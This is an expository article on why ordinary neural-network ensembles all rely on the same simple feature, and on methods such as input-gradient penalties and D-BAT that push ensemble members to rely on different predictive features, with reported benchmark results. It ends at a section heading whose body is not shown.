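# Training ensembles of neural networks to rely on different predictive features

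## Why ordinary ensembles all learn the same easy feature

Neural networks trained on the same labelled examples tend to rely on the same cue, even when other cues in those examples would work equally well. Since about 2020, researchers have developed methods that train several networks, together or one after another, and push them to differ so that at least one relies on a cue the others don't use. The motive is mostly practical. A network that recognises birds by the blue sky behind them does very well on photographs like those it was trained on, but fails when the bird is in a kitchen.

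A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label, such as "bird". In a neural network, this function depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the training loss, which is large when the network's outputs disagree with the correct labels and close to zero when they match. The standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small random batch of examples. A random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the batches, so ten seeds give ten somewhat different networks. An ordinary ensemble averages the outputs of such networks, and it outperforms its members to the extent that they make different mistakes.

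### Two features that fit equally well

A feature is a property of the input that predicts the label, such as colour, shape or background texture. The smallest case that shows the difficulty comes from a proof in *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022). Every image shows an object with a colour c (0 for blue, 1 for red) and a shape s (0 for round, 1 for square). In the training set the two features are completely correlated, meaning that c = s = label for every image. Half the images show blue round objects with label 0, and the other half show red squares with label 1. Blue squares and red round objects never occur.

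Exactly four rules on c and s fit such data perfectly. A classifier can use colour alone, use shape alone, output 1 only when c and s are both 1, or output 1 when at least one of them is 1. The rules differ only on blue squares and red round objects, which the training set doesn't contain.

Colour and shape would be equally easy to learn if a network received each as a single bit, but it has to extract both from pixels, and one can be much harder to extract than the other. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines the simplicity of a feature as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. In one of the paper's artificial datasets, the first coordinate is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, so a single cut separates them. The second coordinate is 0 for one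 class and either −1 or +1 for the other, which takes two cuts. Both coordinates predict the label perfectly, but the first is simpler. In the running example, colour is the simple feature and shape is the complex one.

### Finding out which feature a network uses

Accuracy on fresh images from the same source cannot separate the four rules, because all four score 100%. Shah and colleagues therefore break one feature on purpose. They take test examples, replace the part that carries one feature with the same part from a randomly chosen other example, leave everything else alone, and measure the accuracy that remains. Randomised-feature accuracy for shape, for instance, is accuracy on images where shape still matches the label and colour is a coin toss. The four rules then come apart:

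| Rule | Answer for a blue square | Answer for a red round object | Randomised-feature accuracy for shape | Randomised-feature accuracy for colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Go by shape | 1 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 if either is 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 75% |

Shah and colleagues found that large networks behave like the top row of the table, relying on the easy feature alone rather than on a bit of both. Each image in their best-known dataset stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs the digit zero with cars, and the other pairs the digit one with trucks. They trained four standard image networks on it (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121), and all four relied wholly on the digit. They measured how well the outputs separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is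 guessing and 1 is perfect. Randomising the digits reduced this score to between 0.50 and 0.52, while randomising the photographs left it at 1.00. Randomising the photographs also hardly changed the distribution of the networks' raw scores, so a contradictory photograph did not even lower their confidence.

GoogLeNet could learn the photographs, reaching 95.4% accuracy on the cars and trucks alone. This is the attainable accuracy for the CIFAR half, defined as what the same architecture achieves when the chosen feature is the only predictive one in training. It is the natural benchmark for any method that claims to recover the complex feature. Networks fall short of it when a simpler feature is also predictive because of extreme simplicity bias, which means they use only the simplest predictive feature and ignore complex ones that predict just as well.

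Pagliardini and colleagues later found the same collapse on their own datasets. An ordinarily trained network scored 12.3% on coloured digits once the colours were random, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. On their version of the digit-and-vehicle images, ordinary training gave 50.0%.

The randomisation test requires knowing what the features are and being able to shuffle one without changing the other. This is easy when each image is two pictures joined together, but nearly impossible when the features are a bird and the sky behind it. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) similarly criticises earlier measurements in general for depending on carefully controlled datasets, and proposes a frequency-based measure instead. The test works well on the artificial datasets that most of the strong claims in this field come from.

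### Why new seeds do not help

A new seed changes where training starts but not which feature is easier to learn. Once a network separates blue from red, its loss on every training example is close to zero, so there is almost no gradient to push the weights towards shape. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on the two-coordinate data described above with added noise coordinates. After training, the weights on the simple coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the complex one, where d is the number of input dimensions, and the weights on the complex coordinate have barely changed from their random starting values.

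In their experiments, training ensemble members from different seeds helped when all features in the data were equally complex. The networks learned different features by chance. Single networks got about 75% of test examples right, and averaging improved on that by roughly 15% with five members and 20% with ten. Different seeds didn't help when the data had one simple but noisy feature among many complex, noiseless ones. Single networks again got 75%, and ensembles of three, five and ten also got 75% because every member relied on the noisy feature and misclassified the same examples.

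Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, ran the comparison at larger scale on images made of four joined pictures. They trained 32 networks at a time, five times over and with several popular regularisers, and every network used the digit and stayed at chance on the other three pictures. Shah and colleagues also found that changing the optimiser, the activation function, the amount of dropout or the scale of the starting weights made no difference. Starting from a network that already relied on the complex features helped somewhat, but further training on data with the simple feature moved the network part of the way back towards that feature. A starting point halfway between that network and a random one ended up relying on the simple feature alone. Building such a starting network also requires training data without the simple feature, and having those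 data makes the method unnecessary.

These are mostly small networks by the standards of 2026, but the effect is apparently not limited to them. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of which hidden patterns networks learn from noisy data, still uses the 2020 findings as background. It also cites work from the same year that used the extreme simplicity bias of Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to construct datasets they fail to learn from.

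### Why more of the same data does not help

If every training image is either blue and round or red and square, colour and shape both fit all the labels, whether there are a thousand images or a billion. Teney and colleagues give the example of bird shapes and blue skies that predict the label "bird" equally well. The same images would serve just as well for a task in which the label is about the sky. Even an infinite sample would not distinguish the two tasks, so the information about which feature is intended has to come from somewhere else.

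Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula that shows exactly where extra data stops counting. They model a network as a learner that looks for the shortest description of the labels. For a candidate rule p and N training examples, the learner minimises

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule wastes by predicting imperfectly. If colour is sometimes wrong and shape never is, then D is positive for colour and zero for shape, and shape wins once N exceeds (L(shape) − L(colour)) / D(colour). Say shape costs 1,000 bits more to describe and colour wastes a tenth of a bit per example: the switch comes at 10,000 examples. Under complete correlation D is zero for both rules, N multiplies nothing, and colour wins at every size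 because it is cheaper to describe.

This is an idealisation, but some evidence supports it. Marty and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with varying amounts of noise in the features. They used the same kind of shuffling test to find the dataset size at which the networks switched features, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. In practice, the switch may still require much more data. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and 49 complex features were always right. The networks used only the simple feature even with 40,000 training examples, which was enough to learn the complex features when the simple one was absent.

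### Why reweighting finds nothing to reweight

One popular approach is to look for training examples on which the easy feature gives the wrong answer and give them more weight. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains one network normally, collects the examples it misclassifies, and trains a second network with extra weight on those. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks at once and gives the second more weight on examples that conflict with the first network's bias.

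This makes sense when the correlation has exceptions. In the Waterbirds dataset, which combines pictures of birds with land or water backgrounds, the background matches the type of bird in 95% of training images. A network that relies on the background therefore misclassifies the 50 or so images in every 1,000 where the two don't match. If each of those 50 is counted nineteen times, the background no longer predicts the label.

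When every round object is blue and every square is red, there are no exceptions, so giving exceptions nineteen times the weight changes nothing. Focusing on the first network's mistakes doesn't help either, because it classifies every training example correctly and the second round of training repeats the first. Pagliardini and colleagues give this explanation for why both methods fail. They also tried searching inside a trained network for a smaller subnetwork free of the bias, which requires the easy feature to be less than perfectly predictive, say 90%. On completely correlated data, the subnetworks did no better than chance, as expected if the network never learned the complex feature and so no part of it could contain that feature.

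Complete correlation is rare in natural datasets, but it is a useful test because it leaves no exceptions for a method to exploit. Any shape information the method recovers must therefore come from the pressure on the models to differ.

### Forcing a difference

The methods that do work here share a recipe. Train a collection of models, all of which must fit the labels, and add to the training loss a diversity penalty that grows when two models behave alike. For models h₁ to hₙ the quantity to minimise is

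(sum of the training losses of all models) + λ × (sum over pairs of how alike the two models are)

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. Some methods minimise this for all models at once; others train a first model normally and then add the penalty for the next. Afterwards the user either averages the models or picks one. Averaging a colour model with a shape model gives an even split on a blue square, which is a reasonable expression of doubt but no help in classifying it. Picking one takes outside information, such as a few labelled examples in which colour and shape disagree.

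Teney and colleagues argue that ordinary training already returns the simplest solution, so a set of solutions that moves away from it has to include more complicated ones. That seems right, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them will use the complex feature, shape. A model can be more complicated than "go by colour" without going by shape, as with the two rules in the bottom half of the table.

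So a lot depends on what the penalty compares. Comparing predictions on the training examples is useless, since every model has to give the same correct labels there. Comparing weights is not much better. As Teney and colleagues point out, reordering a network's internal units changes its weights but not its function, so two networks can have very different weights but behave identically.

Teney and colleagues compare models by their input gradients, the derivatives of a model's output with respect to its input, which show what parts of the input affect the output. The gradient points along the colour feature c for a model that relies on colour and along the shape feature s for one that relies on shape, and a penalty pushes the models' gradients apart at each training example. Pagliardini and colleagues instead compare predictions on unlabelled inputs, which usually come from a different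 distribution than the training data (out-of-distribution). If these inputs include blue squares and red round objects, the colour model and the shape model give opposite answers on them, so a penalty on agreement can separate the two models.

The remaining option is to restrict, before training begins, which directions in input or weight space a new model can use, so that it cannot learn to rely on colour. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) restricts directions in weight space over successive rounds of training. On images that join an MNIST digit to a CIFAR photograph, the middle layers of networks from later rounds contained substantially more information about the photograph than those from early rounds.

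## Penalising models whose input gradients point the same way

Teney and colleagues train the whole collection at once, on the same labelled images. For models g₁ to gₙ and training images x₁ to x_K, they minimise

Σᵢ R(gᵢ) + λ × Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(xₖ) · ∇gⱼ(xₖ)

Here R(gᵢ) is the training loss of model i, and λ is again the strength of the penalty. The input gradient ∇gᵢ(xₖ) gives, for each pixel of image k, the rate at which the model's output rises as that pixel gets brighter. The dot product multiplies two models' gradients pixel by pixel and adds up the results. It is large and positive when both outputs respond strongly to the same pixels in the same direction, and zero when the gradients are orthogonal. If a model has one output per class, the gradient is that of the highest-scoring class. The models start from different random weights because identical models would receive identical updates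 and stay identical.

The penalty uses only the training images, but its purpose is to change what the models predict elsewhere. The argument that it will do so is a first-order approximation. If x is a new image close to a training image x₀, then

g(x) ≈ g(x₀) + (x − x₀) · ∇g(x₀)

Every model has to get x₀ right, so the first term is about the same for all of them. The penalty makes the gradients different, so the second term varies between models and their predictions diverge as x moves away from x₀. This only holds for small steps, though, and replacing a car with a truck is a large step in pixel space. Most of the case for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

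For photographs, Teney and colleagues don't compare gradients at the pixels. A pretrained ResNet first turns the photograph into a list of feature values h, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears anywhere in the image. The collection then consists of small classifiers that take this list as input. Before taking the dot product, they multiply each gradient by the feature values, which gives

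Σ_c (h_c × ∂gᵢ/∂h_c) × (h_c × ∂gⱼ/∂h_c)

If pattern c is absent from the image, h_c is zero and the pattern drops out of the sum, however sensitive the two classifiers are to it. Plain gradients worked well on artificial images, but this version was clearly better on ResNet features. It was chosen largely by trial and error. Cosines, determinants and a penalty on only the most similar pair did no better than the plain sum of dot products. Training the models one after another gave worse results than training them together.

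### An earlier version for medical data

Teney and colleagues learned only after writing their paper that a very similar penalty already existed. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, used it to separate the different rules that fit a dataset, so that an expert could choose between them. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, then made it into a way of training ensembles. They call two models f and g locally independent at an input x if a small step in the direction that raises g fastest leaves f unchanged. That direction is the gradient of g, so for a step of size ε

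f(x + ε∇g(x)) − f(x) ≈ ε × ∇f(x) · ∇g(x)

and f stays the same when the dot product is zero. There is also a statistical reading. If small random noise disturbs the input, both outputs change a little, and the correlation between the two changes is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Orthogonal gradients therefore mean that the two models react to noise independently.

Ross and colleagues penalise the square of this cosine, which is smallest when the gradients are at right angles and does not depend on their length. Teney and colleagues use the plain dot product, which can fall below zero and so is not smallest at right angles. It also depends on the gradients' length, so a model can shrink it by becoming less sensitive to all its inputs.

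The 2019 experiments used small networks on tables of measurements. In the most relevant test, the networks were trained on the half of each dataset closest to the average and tested on the outer half. The penalty raised the ensembles' score for separating the classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, from 0.87 to 0.96 on a dataset called Ionosphere and from 0.92 to 0.96 on one about mushrooms. The score hardly changed on three other datasets. When the ensembles predicted deaths in intensive care, the penalty made no difference with the full dataset of over a million patient visits (0.750 either way), but it raised the score from 0.684 to 0.711 with 1,000 training examples. This makes sense if more rules fit a small dataset than a large one.

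Ordinary networks associated high creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, with a somewhat lower risk of death, which confused the clinicians. Two other measurements in the data, blood urea nitrogen and urine output, carry much the same information. One model in the penalised collection associated high creatinine with a higher risk, as the clinicians expected.

### A three-pixel example

Orthogonal gradients don't guarantee that two models use different features, as an example with three-pixel images shows. Suppose the first two pixels give an object's colour and, for simplicity, the third alone gives its shape. In the training set, all three pixels are +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Consider linear models, which classify an image by the sign of a weighted sum of its pixels. The input gradient of such a model is its list of weights, so it is the same for every image.

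| Model | Weights | Output for the training image (1, 1, 1) | Output when colour is −1 and shape is +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| C | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −1 |

A and B use different features, and their gradients are orthogonal, since 1×0 + 0×0 + 0×1 = 0. They give opposite answers when colour and shape indicate different classes. A and C also have orthogonal gradients, but both use colour. They would disagree only on an image whose two colour pixels differ, and no such image exists if every object has a single colour.

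The first-order argument fails here because the predictions of A and C diverge only when x moves away from a training image in a direction in which real images never vary. B and C fit the training data equally well and have the same penalty with respect to A, so the training objective does not favour B. The simplicity bias presumably favours C. Allowing negative dot products doesn't help either. A model with weights (−1, 2, 0) classifies the training set correctly and has a dot product of −1 with A, but still relies on colour alone.

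Training more models helps because only a limited number of gradients can be orthogonal to one another. Once the gradients of A and C span the two colour pixels, the only orthogonal direction left for a third model is the shape pixel. In general, if the simple feature covers m pixels, m models can have orthogonal gradients without using anything else, but the next model must use other pixels. For the same reason, as Ross and colleagues note, data with D inputs can support at most D locally independent models. Needing m models before one uses other pixels is the worst case, since earlier models may also use them, but for an image m can be in the hundreds.

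Ross and colleagues had already described this failure in 2018. Two models can rely on alternate pixels of the same image, so that their gradients are orthogonal even though the models don't differ in any interesting way. Pixels that hardly vary in the training data cause a similar problem, because models can have very large gradients there without affecting their accuracy. Their remedy was to compress the images into a few meaningful numbers first and apply the penalty to those.

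### Four pictures in one image

The main test of the 2021 method uses collages. Each collage joins four blocks, which are small greyscale pictures: a handwritten digit from MNIST (zero or one), a photographed house number from SVHN (also zero or one), a garment from Fashion-MNIST (pullover or coat) and a vehicle from CIFAR-10 (car or truck). All four blocks agree with the label in each of the 51,200 training collages. Each of the four test sets has 10,240 collages and gives the randomised-feature accuracy for one block, with the other three random.

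Teney and colleagues trained small fully connected networks, with two hidden layers of 16 units, and repeated each experiment five times. For each block, they report the accuracy of the model in the collection that did best on that block's test set. A real user could not make this oracle selection without extra information. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

| Collection | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
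|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 penalised models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 16 penalised models | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| 32 penalised models | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 64 penalised models | 95.5 | 80.9 | 70.7 | 60.8 |
| 96 penalised models | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Attainable accuracy | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

The ordinary models use only the digit. With the penalty, eight models are enough to find the house numbers, but they make little progress on the garments and vehicles. Accuracy on those two improves up to about 32 models and then levels off below what is attainable. Picking the best of 96 models slightly overstates its accuracy, but with 10,240 test images, the best of 96 models guessing at random would score only a little over 51%, so 61.7% on the vehicles is clearly not luck.

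The drop to 72.1% on house numbers with 16 models looks odd. Teney and colleagues attribute it to noise, and the standard deviation across the five runs was 10.3 points. With that much variation, a user who trains one collection can't count on getting the average result. Another drawback, shown in the first column, is that the best model on the digits loses about four points.

The models specialise, which matters if someone will pick only one of them. In a collection of 32, the best model on house numbers scored 79.3% there, 51.0% on the digits and 51.4% on the vehicles, so it did not use the easy feature at all. The separation is not perfect, because the best model on vehicles also scored 56.1% on garments. More models used the digits or the garments than the house numbers or the vehicles, so a model picked at random is less likely to use either of the last two.

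Teney and colleagues have no rule for how many models to train. With too few, a single model may mix a useful feature with a misleading one, and with too many, several models may each learn only part of the useful feature.

### Smaller gains on photographs

Biased Activity Recognition, or BAR, is a set of photographs of six activities. Each activity appears in one kind of setting in the training images and in another in the test images. Climbers, for example, are on rock in training and on ice in the test. Teney and colleagues trained 64 classifiers on frozen ResNet-50 features, again in five runs. With the penalty, the best model's score rose from 64.9% to 67.1%, the average model's from 62.0% to 64.4%, and that of the ensemble of all 64 from 63.1% to 66.1%.

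The rise in the average is a bit surprising, since encouraging variety could produce as many worse models as better ones. Their explanation is that the penalty pushes the models towards complexity, and the more complex features happen to be the right ones on BAR.

Regularisers that don't compare models with one another did almost as well on BAR. Penalising the size of each model's own gradient gave a best model at 67.0%, and so did penalising the size of its outputs (spectral decoupling). The ensemble was better with the pairwise penalty, but only by about a point (66.1% against 65.2% for spectral decoupling). Teney and colleagues also chose the strength of every regulariser on the test set, because they found no other reliable way to choose it. So BAR is weak evidence that the models improved because they had to differ from each other.

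The second benchmark, PACS, has seven classes of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The models train on three styles and are tested on the fourth. Averaged over the four possible test styles, the accuracy of the best of 64 models, again chosen by oracle selection, rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. It rose most on cartoons, from 78.7% to 81.1%, and did not improve on photographs, where it was already 96.2%. The accuracy of the ensemble of all 64 rose less, from 82.0% to 82.5%.

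Teney and colleagues also checked whether the model they had selected as best merely fitted the PACS test images. They took the model that did best on the paintings and used it, without further training, to detect horses and people in another image collection, VLCS. It scored 79.7 out of 100 for separating the classes, compared with 74.6 for the best ordinary model and between 73.5 and 76.3 for the other regularisers. This is better evidence than the PACS figures because they did not use the VLCS images to choose the model. But the scores have no error bars, and combining the penalty with spectral decoupling lowered the score to 74.5, so it would be good to see the experiment repeated.

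### What happens with two models

Pagliardini and colleagues tried the penalty with only two classifiers. Each image showed a zero or a one above a seven or a nine, and the top digit was the simple feature. They ran the method five times directly on the pixels and five times through a small convolutional network. With the settings that gave the best compromise, the classifiers lost accuracy on ordinary test images and were still not particularly good at either feature. With settings that kept ordinary accuracy close to 100%, accuracy on images with random top digits improved only marginally. Their own method, which trains a second model to disagree with the first on unlabelled images, recovered both features. They attribute the failure to the many ways in which gradients can be orthogonal "while still encoding identical information", which is the problem with models A and C above.

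They concede that more classifiers might give better results, and using only two is a harsh test of a method whose published collage results all used at least eight. The comparison was also uneven because their second model had access to unlabelled images in which the two digits varied independently, while the gradient penalty had only the training images, in which the digits never did.

But later work from Teney's own group partly supports the objection. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) reran the 2021 penalty on the collages. With eight models it reached only 53.5% on the house numbers and 50.5% on the vehicles, where the 2021 paper had reported 82.1% and 55.8%. The networks must have differed somewhat, because the attainable accuracy on house numbers was 92.4% instead of 89.7%, but that hardly accounts for a gap of nearly 30 points. With 128 models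 the rerun gave 84.9% on house numbers, 71.6% on garments and 61.5% on vehicles, almost exactly the 2021 result for 96 models. The squared-cosine penalty needed even more models. With 1,024 it still reached only 58.1% on the house numbers, though it reached 63.0% on the vehicles.

Training more models is a fair reply to the criticism from Pagliardini and colleagues, but nobody can predict whether eight will be enough or more than a hundred will be needed. Teney and colleagues objected in 2022 that methods which train only two models could not cover a dataset with four features. This is true if each model learns only one feature, but Pagliardini and colleagues also trained collections of five models.

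### Limiting the gradients to realistic changes

The 2022 paper's main contribution is a version of the method that needs far fewer models. It builds on the observation that natural images occupy only a small part, usually called the data manifold, of the space of possible pixel grids. If two models' gradients differ only in directions that lead off the manifold, the models make the same predictions on every real image.

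In the three-pixel example, real objects have a single colour, so the first two pixels are always equal. A realistic change either moves both colour pixels together or moves the shape pixel. Projecting each model's gradient onto the manifold removes the part that does not correspond to a realistic change. The gradients of A, (1, 0, 0), and C, (0, 1, 0), both become (½, ½, 0), so these two models now look identical. The gradient of B stays at (0, 0, 1), orthogonal to both.

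Projecting the gradients and then applying the penalty, as Ross and colleagues had suggested in 2019, did not work in early experiments with nonlinear networks. Teney and colleagues instead keep the squared-cosine penalty on the full gradients and add a second term to the loss,

‖proj(∇g(x)) − ∇g(x)‖²

which is the squared distance between a gradient and its projection. It is ½ for A and C and zero for B. A colour model with weights (½, ½, 0) also brings it to zero. Two models can then satisfy both terms completely, one on colour and one on shape, and there is no room for a third.

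The method needs unlabelled images to determine which changes are realistic. For the collages, Teney and colleagues used the training and test images together, without labels, so that the four blocks occurred in all combinations. In the toy example's training images alone, all three pixels change together, so the only realistic change would be to flip colour and shape at once, and the projected gradients of A, B and C would all be the same. Needing extra data is a considerable drawback, since the 2021 penalty used only the training set.

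They estimated that the collages vary in about 24 independent ways. They modelled this variation with either principal component analysis, which finds the straight directions along which the images vary most, or a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into 24 numbers and reconstructs it. The autoencoder worked better overall. Training 4 to 24 models gave good results, but performance broke down above 24, as expected if there are only about 24 realistic directions to divide among the models. Pictures of the gradients show that, with the cosine penalty alone, each model responded to one or a few isolated pixels. With the extra term, the models responded to whole regions of the image, even though nothing in these fully connected networks favours neighbouring pixels.

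A further step removes both penalties and fine-tunes the models. For every training image, each pixel goes to the model with the largest gradient there, and the other models see a random value from another image in its place. The models stay different because they now receive different parts of the image, and they no longer have to trade accuracy against the penalty. The results, again for the best model on each block and in per cent, were:

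| Collection | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 penalty, 128 models | 98.7 | 84.9 | 71.6 | 61.5 |
| 2022 method, 8 models | 96.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| 2022 method, 8 models, fine-tuned | 99.7 | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.4 |
| Attainable accuracy | 99.9 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 |

Before fine-tuning, eight models do as well as 128 did on the house numbers and vehicles, but about ten points worse on the garments. Fine-tuning closes nearly all of the gap to the attainable accuracy, which suggests that the models were already using roughly the right parts of the image and that the penalties were lowering their accuracy. The 2022 paper also describes a way to merge several models into one by training a new network on all the pixels that the selected models use. Ordinary averaging of the models failed completely on the collages.

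The extension also did better on real data than the penalty alone. In the Camelyon17 dataset, the task is to recognise tumours in tissue images from hospitals that contributed no training data. Teney and colleagues trained 12 linear classifiers on the frozen features of an existing network. The ordinary classifier scored 68.4% on the test hospital. The best penalised classifier reached 74.6%, restricting the gradients to realistic changes raised this to 81.6%, and fine-tuning and merging brought it to 82.5%. The direct projection that had failed earlier worked well for linear classifiers.

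Pagliardini and colleagues also object that a shared pretrained network may already have lost the complex feature, in which case no penalty on the classifiers above it can recover it. In the Camelyon17 results, the frozen features evidently still contained useful information that the ordinary classifier did not use. However, absolute accuracy depended heavily on the choice of pretrained network, and the features in Camelyon17 are not completely correlated as they are in the collages, so the objection still stands for data with complete correlation.

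The gains were smaller on the yes-or-no questions in GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs. With three models, the best accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.9% on questions with common answers, and from 66.5% to 72.5% on questions with rare answers. With the penalty but not the extra term, accuracy on questions with rare answers was only 67.1% with three models, but reached 69.6% with 16.

### Whether diversity costs accuracy

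Later researchers disagree about how well gradient penalties preserve accuracy on the training task. *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (2023) uses a related idea to make ensemble members differ, and argues that pushing their gradients apart, unlike pushing their predictions apart, does not worsen their fit to the training points. This is right in principle, because a model's gradient at a training point can change without changing its output there.

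*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) reports the opposite. In early experiments with explicit penalties, including the 2021 one, the penalty could overpower the training signal and leave models that were diverse but inaccurate. The paper's preferred alternative adds a different fixed random function to each member before training, which creates variety without a penalty. The paper describes the accuracy problem for several kinds of penalty together and gives no numbers for it, so it's unclear how much of the problem was due to gradient penalties.

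The earlier experiments mostly support the less optimistic view. The best digit model on the collages lost about four points in 2021, the pairs that Pagliardini and colleagues trained could not use a second feature and also reach good accuracy, and fine-tuning without the penalties raised accuracy on all four blocks in 2022. This is probably because training points are not isolated. If two images of different classes lie close together, every accurate model needs a steep gradient somewhere between them, and these gradients cannot all be orthogonal. In the extreme case, which Ross and colleagues recognised in 2019, the data completely determine the boundary between the classes and leave room for only one model.

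## D-BAT: training a second model to disagree on unlabelled data

D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) applies its penalty to a separate set of unlabelled images. Gradient penalties instead act at the training images, where every model also has to give the right label. Pagliardini and colleagues released D-BAT in 2022 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023.

Ordinary training produces the first model, which classifies images by colour in the running example. Its weights then stay fixed. The second model starts from new random weights and learns from the same labelled images, but is penalised for agreeing with the first model on the unlabelled images, which should include some blue squares and red round objects.

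### How wrong the first model could be

Without labels, nobody can measure the first model's error on the unlabelled images, but it is possible to put an upper limit on it. Write L(h, h′) for the share of unlabelled images on which two functions h and h′ give different labels. Let h₁ be the first model, and let h* be a function that is right on both the training images and the unlabelled ones. The error of h₁ is then L(h₁, h*). Since h* fits the training data, it belongs to the set F of all functions that do, and so

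L(h₁, h*) ≤ max over h in F of L(h₁, h)

D-BAT trains the second model to try to find the function that reaches this maximum. For example, an unlabelled set might contain equal numbers of blue squares and red round objects. Of the four rules that fit the training data, "1 only if both are 1" and "1 if either is 1" each differ from the colour rule on half of the set, and the shape rule differs on all of it. The colour model would therefore be wrong on every object if shape were the intended feature.

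Older theory on adapting models to new data takes the maximum over all functions, including those that get the training labels wrong. The worst case is then always a function that contradicts h₁ everywhere, which gives no information about shape. Pagliardini and colleagues get a tighter limit by allowing only functions that fit the training data.

If the collection contains both a colour model and a shape model, at least one of them gets half or more of the conflicting images right, whichever of the four rules is correct. This only helps a user who can find out which model is better, because when one model's rule is correct, the other model gets every conflicting image wrong.

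The argument assumes that h* exists, but it would not if two hospitals had different standards for calling the same tissue a tumour, since no single function could match both. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a model to transfer between tasks with no common solution, which seems fair. A bigger worry is that F is enormous for real images. A flexible network can fit the training labels and still give almost any answer elsewhere, so the worst-case function may not be a sensible reading of the data.

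### The agreement loss

For two classes, the penalty on one unlabelled image is

−log(p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0))

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. If each model drew a label at random according to its own probabilities, the sum in brackets would be the chance that the two labels differ. When both models give class 1 a probability of 0.9, this chance is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the loss is 1.71. When the second model gives class 1 only 0.1, the chance rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20.

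| First model's probability for class 1 | Loss if the second model gives 0.9 | Loss if it gives 0.5 | Loss if it gives 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 2.23 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

The top row shows that the penalty has no effect where the first model is undecided. This is rarely a problem under extreme simplicity bias, because a network that ignores the complex feature stays confident even when that feature contradicts its prediction.

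The second model minimises its ordinary training loss plus α times the average agreement loss, where α corresponds to λ in the general recipe. If the first model is certain of class 1, the agreement loss becomes −log p₂(0), which is the ordinary training loss for an image with label 0. When the first model is confident, D-BAT is therefore almost the same as training the second model on the unlabelled images with the first model's predictions reversed, and weighting that loss by α. The agreement loss averages a separate term for each image, so small batches are enough to compute it, whereas a penalty on mutual information needs many images at once.

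With more than two classes, Pagliardini and colleagues pick one class, which can be either model's top answer, and merge the others into "not that class". Suppose the second model's top answer for a digit is 3, with probability 0.8, and the first model gives 3 a probability of 0.6. The chance that exactly one of them draws a 3 is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, so the loss is 0.82. If the first model gives 3 a probability of only 0.1, the loss is 0.30. Merging the classes is a bit crude, because a draw of 5 from one model and 7 from the other counts as agreement, but it keeps the two-class formula.

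D-BAT can add further models one at a time, penalising each for its average agreement with all the earlier ones. In a two-class task, if a confident colour model and a confident shape model give opposite answers on a blue square, any answer from a third model will match one of them. The third model's average penalty is −½ log p(0) − ½ log p(1), which is smallest when both probabilities are one half. On such images the penalty pushes the third model towards an uncertain prediction, whatever other features it could use.

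Training uses a smooth loss like this one instead of the share of images on which the two models' labels differ, because that share changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Minimising the smooth loss does not always maximise the real disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with more than two classes, two losses from related work can miss the best solution even with unlimited data and no restriction on the model. It proposes −log(1 − p) instead, where p is the probability that the second model gives to the first model's label, and proves that this loss does not have the same problem. With two classes, all three losses are equivalent.

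Marchant and colleagues point out that D-BAT's own loss lacks such a proof. But it becomes −log(1 − p) when the first model predicts the class picked out with certainty, so with the confident networks considered here, it should behave much like the replacement loss. Marchant and colleagues' experiments were about estimating errors and detecting changes in the data, so they don't show whether a better loss would recover more of a complex feature.

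### Why the second model should use shape

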